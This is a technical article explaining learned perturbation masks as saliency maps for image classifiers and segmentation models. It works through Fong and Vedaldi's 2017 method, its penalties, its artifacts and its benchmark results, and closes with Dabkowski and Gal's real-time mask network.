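# Learned perturbation masks as saliency maps for image classifiers and segmentation models

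## What a saliency map explains, and why per-pixel outputs are harder

A learned perturbation mask helps explain a computer vision model's output. An optimisation procedure searches for the parts of an image whose removal makes a chosen output drop sharply, or for the parts that are enough on their own to preserve it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) introduced the method for models that label whole images in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) extended it to models that label every pixel in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*. Both papers build on older work on explaining image classifiers, which is also the source of most of the vocabulary.

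An image classifier takes an image and returns one number per class, the class score or logit. A softmax function then turns the scores $S_c$ into confidences that are positive and add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each confidence depends on the scores of all three classes. If the second score drops from 1 to −1 and the others stay the same, the first confidence rises to 0.84, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class than before. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores to generate images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a confidence just by lowering the other classes' scores. Fong and Vedaldi lowered the softmax confidence in their 2017 experiments, but *Understanding Deep Networks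 via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) went back to the score before the softmax.

Attribution means finding which parts of an input are responsible for a model's output. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, an image-sized map that scores how much each part of the input matters. The 2019 paper on extremal perturbations explicitly treats the model as a function from an image to a single number. A classifier readily supplies that number, such as the score of the predicted class, but a segmentation model doesn't, because it produces an output for every pixel.

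### Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, in which each pixel has a fixed weight, and took the size of that weight as the pixel's importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image $I_0$ its first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivative of the class score at $I_0$. Backpropagation computes this derivative for all pixels in one backward pass. For a colour image, they kept the largest absolute value among each pixel's three channels. A pixel therefore scores high if a small change to it would change the class score a lot.

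They also tested whether gradient maps locate objects. A colour-based segmentation algorithm grew each map into a region, and they submitted the box around that region to the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their method, was fully supervised. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is. But locating the object doesn't necessarily show that a map explains the classifier's decision, because the map can highlight a dog that the classifier didn't use. Fong and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers validate most saliency maps after the fact in roughly this way.

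Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, measured the effect of occlusion by sliding a grey square over an image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture with several objects, the strongest feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class fell when the square covered the dog. The result at each position is easy to interpret because it is a measured change in the output.

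The map depends on the size of the square, though. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure on the same image with patches of different sizes, and only the larger patches produced maps that emphasized the main subject. The procedure is also slow because the model has to run once for every position of the square. Ancona and colleagues cite a perturbation method that can take hours for a single image.

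Occluding one region at a time can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If a model outputs the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each gets an importance of zero, even though removing both takes the output to 0. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, list such missed interactions as the main limitation of direct perturbation. Ancona and colleagues found a similar effect with a handwritten zero. They deleted pixels in the order given by each of two maps, one from single-pixel occlusion and one from Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Deleting by the occlusion map changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect.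 A learned mask avoids one-at-a-time testing by removing many regions together.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, rather than the pixels. It weights each feature map by its average gradient, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap (14 by 14 cells for the classifiers VGG and AlexNet) of the regions that support the class.

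### Where a raw gradient misleads

A gradient map can rank an input first even when that input contributes nothing to the output. Let $f = 2a + 0.1b$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 5$, so the output is 0.5. The gradient is 2 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so the map ranks $a$ first by a factor of twenty. But $a$ contributes $2 \times 0 = 0$ to the output, while $b$ contributes all of it, $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

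The gradient is a correct answer to a different question. Raising $a$ by 1 would lift the output from 0.5 to 2.5, and raising $b$ by 1 would lift it only to 0.6. Ancona and colleagues separate the two readings as local attribution (how the output reacts to tiny changes) and global attribution (what a feature contributes compared with its absence). Their example is a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. Anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the gradient and choose the second. Anyone asking where the 115,000 dollars came from should credit the first with 105,000 and the second with 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second contribution, which does not fit its own total.)

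Fong and Vedaldi made the same objection to gradient saliency for images. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector $w$, so every image gets the same map, which hardly explains the output for any particular image. For the linear case, they instead measure how the output responds to deletion. They multiply the image by a mask and differentiate with respect to the mask, which gives weight times input, $w \odot x_0$. In the example above, this correctly gives 0 and 0.5. They suspected that a milder form of the same problem explains why gradient maps of deep networks look diffuse, with strong responses in areas that hold no obvious information.

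Weight times input also implicitly assumes that "absent" means zero. If absence meant $a = 1$, replacing the actual $a = 0$ with its absent value would raise the output by 2, so $a$ would have a contribution of −2. The same problem arises with images, because removed pixels have to be replaced with something and no replacement is neutral.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy even weak versions of both the local and the global notion. Its global requirement is completeness, which means that the scores in the map must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline input. The two notions conflict even in a linear model, because a purely local map is the same for every input and its scores therefore cannot add up to an output that varies. Perturbation masks fall under the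 global notion because they concern what happens when image content is removed.

### Choosing which output to explain

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class label. The model outputs a grid with the height and width of the image and one layer per class. Each pixel has its own softmax over the classes, and its label is the class with the highest confidence. Semantic segmentation is the best-known case of dense prediction, in which a model outputs a value or class for every pixel. A standard benchmark is Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded the scenes with two-megapixel cameras, labelled 30 classes and kept 19 for evaluation (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016).

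For an image of 1024 by 2048 pixels and 19 classes, a segmentation model outputs 1024 × 2048 × 19 = 39,845,888 numbers. Each has its own gradient with respect to about 6.3 million input values (three colour channels per pixel), so the complete table of derivatives would have about 250 trillion entries. That is too many to inspect, and most would be redundant. Adding up all the "car" confidences in the image would give one number, but the resulting map would not separate the evidence for a car on the left from the evidence for a car on the right.

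So the user has to choose. The usual choice is a class $c$ and a request region $R$, the set of output pixels whose prediction needs explaining, and the number to explain is the mean confidence for $c$ over $R$. Hoyer and colleagues define it this way for the gradient maps that they compare with their learned masks:

$$S(x,R,c) = \frac{\sum_u R(u)\, f_c(x)(u)}{\sum_u R(u)}$$

Here $f_c(x)(u)$ is the confidence for class $c$ at pixel $u$, and $R(u)$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Suppose the region has four pixels with "car" confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so their mean is 0.7. If hiding a stretch of road next to the car changes these to 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean falls by 0.3, to 0.4.

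Averaging the per-pixel confidences gives a single number, so any saliency method for classifiers can be applied, but it also loses information. If four pixels start with a mean confidence of 0.7 and their confidences change to 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1, the mean stays the same even though the fourth pixel has almost certainly changed its label.

Another way to reduce the output to one number is to sum the logits over the chosen pixels. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020) uses this sum in place of the class score in Seg-Grad-CAM, an adaptation of Grad-CAM to segmentation that can explain one pixel or a whole region. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) keeps the same definition for driving scenes. For a fixed region, a sum and a mean differ only by a constant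 factor, so they rank the pixels identically. The choice between them matters when a loss function combines the number with another term, such as the size of a mask, because a sum grows with the region. Using logits instead of confidences can also change the map. The confidence for "car" can fall because the score for "truck" rose, and a map built on the "car" logit would not show this.

The explanation also depends on whether the region comes from the model's prediction or a human annotation. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) sums the logits over the pixels that the model labelled as polyp. This works for explaining why the model marked an area, but not why it overlooked a polyp, because the sum excludes the missed pixels. For those pixels, the region would have to come from a human annotation.

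The choice of output also makes little difference if the attribution method barely responds to it. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a gradient method with altered backward rules, produced almost the same map for "cat" and for "dog" in a photograph of both. This is a nuisance when explaining a classifier, but it would defeat the purpose in segmentation, where the whole aim may be to compare two regions of one image. Choosing the output well also does not fix a faulty method. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites earlier findings that Grad-CAM can highlight areas that do not contribute to the prediction, and notes that Seg-Grad-CAM inherits this flaw.

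Segmentation also changes what a reader wants from the map. Readers already expect a car's pixels to matter for labelling the car, so the context, meaning the part of the image outside the request region, is often more informative. *Gastro-Intestinal Tract Segmentation Using an Explainable 3D Unet* (2023) describes a Seg-Grad-CAM result on Cityscapes in which the map for "sky" highlighted the trees. A classifier has one output for the whole image, so there is no such division between the region being explained and its context.

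### Overlap scores and the mask convention

Two overlap scores recur in this literature, both for rating a segmentation against the human annotation and for measuring how far a segmentation changes when part of the image disappears. Let TP be the number of pixels that both segmentations assign to a class, FP the number that only the prediction assigns to it, and FN the number that only the reference does. Then

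$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a model marks 4 pixels as "car", the annotation marks 6, and 3 are in both, then TP = 3, FP = 1 and FN = 3. The IoU is 3/7, or 0.43, and the Dice score is 6/10, or 0.60. Both scores run from 0 to 1. For a single pair of segmentations, either can be computed from the other (Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)), and Dice is never lower than IoU. An IoU from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a Dice score from another. Cordts and colleagues count pixels over the whole test set and warn that this favours objects that cover a large area.

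Computed this way, both scores depend only on the predicted labels. If hiding the road lowers the confidence of every "car" pixel from 0.9 to 0.6, those pixels are still labeled "car" and the Dice score between the old and new segmentations is 1, while their mean confidence has dropped by 0.3.

A mask, finally, is a grid $m$ of values between 0 and 1 laid over the image. From here on, **1 keeps a pixel and 0 removes it**, and values in between mix the original $x$ with a fill $a$:

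$$\hat{x}(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,a(u)$$

With a mask value of 0.25, a pixel keeps 25% of its original brightness and takes the other 75% from the fill, so a pixel of brightness 200 with a fill of 100 becomes 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 100 = 125. Hoyer and colleagues use this convention, as do Fong and colleagues in 2019. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 paper also uses it for constant and noise fills, but its printed formula for blurring is reversed, so the blur is strongest where the mask is 1. When the aim is to delete evidence, the explanation is the area where the mask is close to 0, so Fong and Vedaldi subtract their learned masks from 1 before comparing them with other saliency maps.

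## Learning a mask for an image classifier (2017)

Fong and Vedaldi objected that although earlier saliency maps looked intuitive, nobody had defined what the maps meant. They proposed treating an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs. Anyone can check such a rule by giving the model those inputs and counting how often the prediction fails.

### Explanations as testable rules

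Suppose a classifier $f$ is meant to return +1 for pictures of robins and −1 for everything else. One explanation of $f$ is the rule that $f(x) = +1$ exactly when $x$ shows a robin. If the rule fails on 3 of 100 images, its error is 0.03. Fong and Vedaldi use this expected error to measure how faithful an explanation is. The robin rule is easy to understand but nearly useless, because its error is just the classifier's error rate. A more interesting rule is that $f(x) = f(x')$ whenever $x'$ is a rotated copy of $x$. Testing this rule requires rotated copies but no labels.

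A rule can also be accurate and almost empty. "The output stays the same under rotations of up to $\theta$ degrees" is trivially true for $\theta = 0$, while the rule for 30 degrees implies the one for 10. The most informative version is therefore the one with the largest angle that still predicts well. In general, the search for an explanation becomes an ordinary learning problem over a set of candidate rules $Q$:

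$$\min_{Q} \; \lambda R(Q) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Q(x_i; f), x_i, f)$$

Here $L$ is the rule's prediction error on image $x_i$, and $R$ is a penalty that favours simple or informative rules. For rotations, $R = -\theta$.

A saliency map is a local rule about how a classifier responds to one image $x_0$ and altered copies of it. The gradient is also such a rule, for small changes in pixel values. A useful rule about missing content has the form "the robin score drops sharply if this region is removed". This rule is more informative when the region is small, because deleting the whole image would lower almost any confident score.

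### Three fills and a misprint

Deleting a region requires something to put in its place. Ideally, the altered image would look like a photograph that a camera could have taken, but Fong and Vedaldi had no model of how images arise and used three simple substitutes. Two of them use the mixing formula from the previous section, with $a(u) = \mu_0$, an average colour, for the constant fill and $a(u) = \eta(u)$, Gaussian noise that they draw separately for each pixel, for the noise fill. The third is blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. If $\Phi(x_0; m)$ denotes the edited image, its value at pixel $u$ under blur is

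$$\Phi(x_0;m)(u) = \sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(v-u)\,x_0(v), \qquad \sigma(u) = \sigma_0\,(1-m(u))$$

where $g_\sigma$ is a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ whose weights add up to 1. The maximum width $\sigma_0$ is 10 pixels.

The 2017 paper prints $m(u)$ instead of $1 - m(u)$ here, the reversal mentioned earlier. This contradicts the other two fills and the area penalty, which penalises mask values below 1. The 2019 follow-up by Fong and colleagues scales the blur by $1 - m(u)$. The misprint probably comes from mixing two conventions, since Fong's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), summarises the 2017 method using the opposite convention, in which 1 perturbs a pixel fully and 0 leaves it unchanged.

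With blur, an intermediate mask value sets the kernel width rather than mixing the pixel with a fill. A value of 0.25 gives a width of 7.5 pixels, so the average covers a somewhat smaller neighbourhood than at full strength. Blurring removes texture and outlines but leaves the broad colours in place. A patch of uniform colour looks the same before and after, so a blur mask cannot show that a classifier relied on that patch.

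### Deletion and preservation

Let $f_c$ be the softmax confidence for class $c$. The deletion objective looks for a small region whose removal makes this confidence collapse:

$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lambda\,\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))$$

The first term is the area penalty, the sum of $1 - m(u)$ over the mask. Without it, removing everything would usually be an excellent solution. The preservation objective looks for a small region that is enough to maintain the confidence on its own:

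$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lambda\,\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))$$

The two objectives can produce different masks for the same image. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the larger of two equal inputs, a deletion mask must remove both inputs to bring the output to 0, but a preservation mask need keep only one. In a photograph of two dogs, a deletion mask may therefore cover both dogs, while a preservation mask may cover only the clearer one.

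Gradient descent minimises either objective. Each step computes the derivative of the confidence with respect to the mask at the current, partly deleted image, and adjusts the mask. Fong and Vedaldi describe their method as accumulating information over many such derivatives, whereas a gradient saliency map comes from a single derivative at the intact image.

Fong and Vedaldi preferred deletion in practice. *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* shows masks from both objectives side by side, and they judged the deletion masks better by eye. They argue that an image always contains some evidence to delete. If the classifier starts with low confidence in the right class, a preservation mask has to amplify weak evidence, which is hard to do without introducing artifacts. But deletion can lower the confidence by at most its starting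 value, so an image that starts at 0.001 leaves the optimiser almost nothing to gain.

### Why optimisation finds artifacts

Minimising the deletion objective as written often produces an uninformative mask. Fong and Vedaldi show two such failures on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. In both cases, the optimiser lowered the network's confidence in all five top classes together.

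The first image shows a cup of espresso. With all three fills applied jointly, the learned mask drew structured swirls along the rim. The second shows a maypole against the sky. With a constant fill, the mask left the pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. In the figures as Fong reprints them, the confidence for "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000 and for "maypole" from 0.9568 to 0.0000. Both masks do very well by the objective alone, because they eliminate the score while covering little of the image.

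This happens because a classifier learns only from natural images. Its outputs for other images are largely unconstrained, and some of those images lie very close to natural ones. Researchers had already used this to make adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to make a network predict the wrong label. Computing such a change means following the gradient of the class score, as mask optimisation also does. In his tutorial slides, *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution*, Vedaldi (2019) wrote, "Adversarial perturbations attract gradient descent". A mask with thousands of free values can form an adversarial pattern, which rarely happens when occluding with a square because its shape isn't optimised.

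The constant and noise fills make it easier to draw lines with the mask. Every mask edge creates a border between the photograph and the fill, and if their colours differ, the border is a sharp line that the network may respond to. A blurred copy has roughly the same colours as the original, so its borders are fainter.

### Four remedies

The first remedy follows from the idea that an explanation is a predictor. A good predictor should work on cases outside its training data, and a mask that works only when every pixel lines up is in effect overfitted to one image. So at each step Fong and Vedaldi shift the image by a small random distance relative to the mask and minimise the average score over these shifts. In the main paper, they draw the shift from whole numbers between 0 and 3 pixels. A pattern of fine lines that depends on exact alignment stops working under such shifts, but they barely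 change how a mask over a dog's face affects the score.

The second is a total variation penalty, which sums the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta = 3$, a drop from 1 to 0 between two adjacent cells adds $1^3 = 1$ to the penalty. The same drop in four steps of 0.25 adds $4 \times 0.25^3 = 0.0625$, one sixteenth as much. With $\beta = 1$, both would add 1. A large $\beta$ therefore favours gentle slopes over hard edges and heavily penalises swirls and thin strokes, which consist mostly of edges.

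Third, the optimiser adjusts a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells instead of setting a value for every pixel. For a 224 by 224 image, this reduces the number of free values from 50,176 to 784. Each cell controls a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the mask cannot contain finer detail.

Enlarging a coarse mask would normally leave visible block edges, and those could act as artifacts themselves. The last remedy is to smooth the enlarged mask with a Gaussian 5 pixels wide. Writing $M$ for the enlarged, smoothed mask, the full objective is

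$$\min_{m} \; \lambda_1 \|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_{u} \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau); M))\big]$$

$$M(v) = \sum_u g_{\sigma_m}(v/s - u)\,m(u)$$

where $\tau$ is the random shift and $s$ the enlargement factor. The penalties apply to the small mask and the score to the enlarged one.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Output to lower | softmax confidence of the target class |
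| Fill | blur, maximum width 10 pixels |
| Mask | 28 by 28 cells, enlarged 8 times, smoothed with width 5 |
| Random shift | 0 to 3 pixels |
| Optimiser | Adam (a variant of gradient descent), 300 steps, learning rate 0.1 |
| Area penalty $\lambda_1$ | 0.0001 |
| Total variation penalty $\lambda_2$ | 0.01 |
| Exponent $\beta$ | 3 |

The result also depends on the mask that optimisation starts from. Fong and Vedaldi tried random masks and masks set uniformly to 0, 0.5 or 1, but got the best results from a circular mask in the middle of the image. They chose the smallest circle that removed at least 99% of the score that a full blur would remove, and softened its edge before starting, again to avoid artifacts. If no circle removed that much, optimisation started from a fully blurred image.

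They did not switch the remedies off one at a time, so the paper does not show which of them are effective. The maypole's caption lists the default learning rate, penalty weights and exponent, so a total variation penalty of that strength did not prevent the marks in the sky when the fill was a constant colour. The cup mask is less informative because both penalty weights were a tenth of the defaults.

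### What the penalty weights decide

The weights determine which evidence appears in the map. As the formula is written, the area penalty sums over the 784 cells, so removing 100 of them (about 13% of the image) adds a penalty of $100 \times 0.0001 = 0.01$ at the default $\lambda_1$. If removing this region lowers the class confidence by 0.05, the drop exceeds the penalty and the region appears in the explanation. At $\lambda_1 = 0.001$ the penalty is 0.1, twice the drop, so the optimiser keeps the region and the map shows it as irrelevant, even though the classifier and the image are the same. Fong and Vedaldi used the smaller value for their illustrations and the larger for localisation.

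That calculation leaves out the total variation penalty, which can be larger than the area penalty. If the 100 cells form a 10 by 10 square with hard edges, its border has 40 unit steps, which add a penalty of $40 \times 0.01 = 0.4$, forty times the area penalty at the default. Spreading each step over four cells reduces this to about 0.025. Adding the area penalty of 0.01 gives a total of roughly 0.035, so the removal is still worthwhile, but only with soft edges. An implementation that averages the penalties over the cells instead of summing them makes every penalty 784 times smaller, so the same weights no longer have the same effect.

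The method does not determine how to weigh the mask's area against the classifier's confidence. Fong and colleagues criticized their own method for this in 2019, noting that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, and that different weights produce different masks with no clear way to compare them. Their successor method fixes the area of the mask in advance, and other researchers later measured how much the masks depend on such settings.

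### Does removing the region suppress the class?

The first group of experiments tests the masks on their own terms, by editing images and measuring GoogLeNet's confidence. The paper rescales each confidence so that 1 corresponds to the original image and 0 to a fully blurred one:

$$p' = \frac{p - p_b}{p_0 - p_b}$$

Here $p$, $p_0$ and $p_b$ are the confidences for the edited, original and fully blurred image. (The footnote prints $p - p_0$ in the numerator, which would put the original image at 0 and the blurred one at −1, whereas the plotted values run from 0 to 1.)

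To compare methods, Fong and Vedaldi cut each saliency map at a series of thresholds, drew the tightest box around what remained, and blurred the image inside the box. For each method, they recorded the smallest box whose blurring removed 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the rescaled confidence. Learned masks gave smaller boxes on average at all four levels than occlusion, Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and two versions of excitation backpropagation. Excitation backpropagation passes a class signal backwards through the network and multiplies it by the activations of each layer.

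This supports the claim that the masks find small regions with a large effect, but the comparison favours them. They are the only maps compared that were optimised to suppress GoogLeNet's score by blurring, and the test also used blurring. Using boxes also puts scattered maps at a disadvantage, because two stray bright pixels in opposite corners of a gradient map force the box to cover nearly the whole image.

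A second experiment tests more directly whether the masks rely on artifacts. Fong and Vedaldi smoothed the learned masks further and thresholded them at values from 0 to 0.95, so that each pixel was either kept or removed and any fine pattern was destroyed. They used the resulting masks to edit 5,000 ImageNet images with each of the three fills, although the optimiser had used only blur. With all three fills, the confidence dropped quickly as the threshold rose. A mask that depended on fine patterns would be unlikely to cause this drop, so the result is good evidence against fine artifacts. It is weaker evidence that the masks found the right regions, because a higher threshold also removes more of the image, which makes some drop inevitable, and the paper reports no comparison with random shapes of the same size.

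### The spoon in the chocolate sauce

When two saliency maps disagree, editing the image can show which one found the evidence the classifier used. For a picture of a pickup truck, contrastive excitation backpropagation highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box there raised the "pickup" confidence from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask, which covered the upper half of the truck, lowered it to 0.018.

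Another picture, labelled "chocolate sauce", shows a jar of sauce and a spoon. The learned mask highlighted the spoon. Fong and Vedaldi had expected the jar, so they blurred each by hand and found that the spoon mattered more. In Fong's reprint, blurring a box chosen for comparison lowers the confidence from 0.610 to 0.351, while blurring a box based on the mask lowers it to 0.015. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, so the network had learned to associate spoons with the label. They looked through some of the pictures and this seemed to be true, but they give no count, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

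The masks seemed to remove more of animals' faces than of their feet. To test this across many images, Fong and Vedaldi took 3,558 images from 76 animal classes with annotated eyes and feet and averaged the mask in a 5 by 5 pixel window around each point. The mean was lower at the eyes in all 76 classes, meaning that the mask removed more there. The value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers but only 1.07 times for bison.

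The masks were also useful against adversarial examples. Masks for adversarial images looked abnormal, and an AlexNet classifier given only the masks could tell adversarial images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy. Applying each mask to its adversarial image restored the network's original label as the top prediction in 40.64% of 5,000 cases, and the original label was always among the top five. So when an artificial pattern in an image drives the output, the mask tends to disrupt that pattern.

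### Localisation and pointing

Fong and Vedaldi also ran the two standard tests of the time, which score a map by how well it coincides with the labelled object. They did not expect to do well, because a deletion mask is meant to cover only the smallest part of the image whose removal matters to the classifier. That part may be a dog's face or a spoon, and a box around the face counts as wrong when the annotation covers the whole dog. Fong later illustrated the general problem with a network that recognises dumbbells by the arms holding them. A perfectly faithful map would highlight the arms and score lower as a result.

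To test localisation, they converted each map into a box for about 50,000 ImageNet images and counted an error if the box's overlap (IoU) with the annotated box was below 0.5. They made the boxes using three thresholding methods. Value thresholding keeps pixels above a fixed level, energy thresholding keeps the strongest pixels that together make up a given share of the map's total, and mean thresholding keeps pixels above a multiple of the map's average. They tuned the level for each method on separate images.

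The pointing game measures only whether the map's highest point lies on an object of the right class. It used 20,721 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each. In each image of the "difficult" subset, the target class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present.

| Method | Error, value (%) | Error, energy (%) | Error, mean (%) | Pointing, all (%) | Pointing, difficult (%) |
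|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 32.68 | 26.16 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.78 | 32.73 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | – | – | 57.0 | 50.95 | 41.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 41.10 | 30.59 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Learned mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 37.49 | 30.64 |

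The learned mask has the lowest localisation error under value thresholding and a middling error under the other two thresholding methods. In the pointing game, it scores barely higher than the plain gradient and more than 13 points below the best method. The paper notes that the mask beats Grad-CAM on difficult images, but the margin is only 0.05 points.

Fong and Vedaldi changed the default settings for these mask results to cover more of each object. They lowered the confidences of the top five classes together and used $\lambda_1 = 0.001$ and $\beta = 2$. With the defaults, they report localisation errors of 48.4%, 46.1% and 46.0%, which are worse than the gradient's under all three thresholdings. The mask's lead over the gradient under value and energy thresholding therefore depended on the choice of settings. Their default pointing results, 36.40% and 28.21%, match the gradient's in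 the main paper to the second decimal, so one of the two documents may contain a copying error.

### Why small objects failed

The weak pointing result may be partly due to very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi noticed the masks often failed to highlight at all. They blamed the area and total variation penalties, based on looking at masks, but did not run an experiment that varied the penalties. The masks' tendency to find parts instead of whole objects does not fully explain the result, since a point on a dog's face still counts as a hit.

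The sizes of the penalties make the diagnosis plausible. They had fitted a distribution to object sizes in 8,000 other COCO images, and its median is about 1,800 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 28 mask cells. About one object in six is smaller than 500 pixels, roughly 8 cells. A hole of 3 by 3 cells with hard edges has a border of 12 unit steps, so its total variation penalty is $12 \times 0.01 = 0.12$, whatever the exponent $\beta$. The area penalty is only 0.009, even at the larger $\lambda_1$. If the class starts with a confidence below 0.12, as it easily might for a small object in a crowded scene, such a hole increases the loss even if it reduces that confidence to zero. A softer hole, with 0 in the centre cell and 0.5 in the eight cells around it, has a total variation penalty of 0.04 at $\beta = 2$ but leaves most of the object only half blurred.

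Smoothing the enlarged mask adds to the problem. If a single cell falls to 0 and its neighbours stay at 1, a Gaussian 5 pixels wide fills most of the hole back in. The final mask value at the centre is about 0.67, so the blur there is about 3.3 pixels wide instead of 10. The hole must be about 3 by 3 cells before its centre comes close to full removal. The techniques that suppress artifacts therefore limit how small a piece of evidence a mask can isolate.

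In the pointing game, many pixels can tie for the highest mask value because the optimiser clips values to the range from 0 to 1. Fong and Vedaldi use the average position of the tied pixels. For a blank mask, which removes nothing, this is the centre of the image, which hits the right class in 27.93% of all cases and 17.86% of difficult ones. When pixels on two separate objects tie, the average can fall on the background between them.

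On COCO, Fong and Vedaldi found that the masks were generally worse for small or partly hidden objects but surprisingly good for very small traffic lights, possibly because the network was confident enough about those that the benefit of removing them outweighed the penalty for doing so.

Fong and Vedaldi tested two variants of occlusion. The first replaced the usual grey squares with soft-edged circles of blur, 35 pixels across, which raised pointing precision slightly, from 44.50% to 45.41%. The second placed blurred circles of random size and position on the image, kept the 10% that lowered the score most, and pointed at the centre of the smallest. Its precision was 42.31%, almost 5 percentage points higher than the learned mask's. Like the learned mask, it used blur and favoured a small region with a large effect, but it involved no gradient descent on a mask and no smoothness penalty.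 They concluded that blurring and looking for the smallest effective region were sound ideas, but that their own implementation had not worked well.

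## Constraining the mask and choosing the fill (2017 to 2025)

The 2017 method optimises a separate mask for each image, usually replaces removed pixels with blur, and uses penalties to keep the mask small and smooth. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers tried replacing the per-image optimisation with a trained network, the blur with generated content, and the penalties with direct limits on the mask's area or shape.

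### Training a network to predict the mask

Optimising one mask takes hundreds of passes through the classifier, which is too slow for video. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a second network, the masker, to produce a mask from an image and a class in a single pass. It processes more than a hundred images per second. Zhang and colleagues call this a global masking model because the same network produces the masks for all images.

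Dabkowski and Gal wanted masks that satisfy the deletion and preservation objectives together. In a photograph of seals, the smallest region that kept the classifier over 90% confident showed parts of one seal's face, while the smallest region whose removal destroyed the prediction was much larger. Their loss for a mask $m$ combines both aims. Let $p_{\text{in}} = f_c(\Phi(x;m))$ be the classifier's confidence for the kept region alone, and $p_{\text{out}} = f_c(\Phi(x;1-m))$ its confidence for the rest of the image:

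$$L(m) = -\log p_{\text{in}} + \lambda_3\, p_{\text{out}}^{\lambda_4} + \lambda_1 TV(m) + \lambda_2 AV(m)$$

The first term is small when the classifier recognises the class from the kept region, and the second is small when it can't recognise the class from the rest. $TV$ is the total variation penalty, here a sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and $AV$ is the average mask value. The ImageNet settings are $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$.

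Because of the exponent $\lambda_4$, removing the last traces of evidence still lowers the second term substantially. If the confidence outside the mask falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the term drops from 1.26 to 0.32. With an exponent of 1, it would drop only from 0.05 to 0.0005. The printed area weight is too low to keep a mask small, because $AV$ never exceeds 1 and the area penalty therefore never exceeds 0.001. The paper may have swapped $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, or the code may scale the terms differently.

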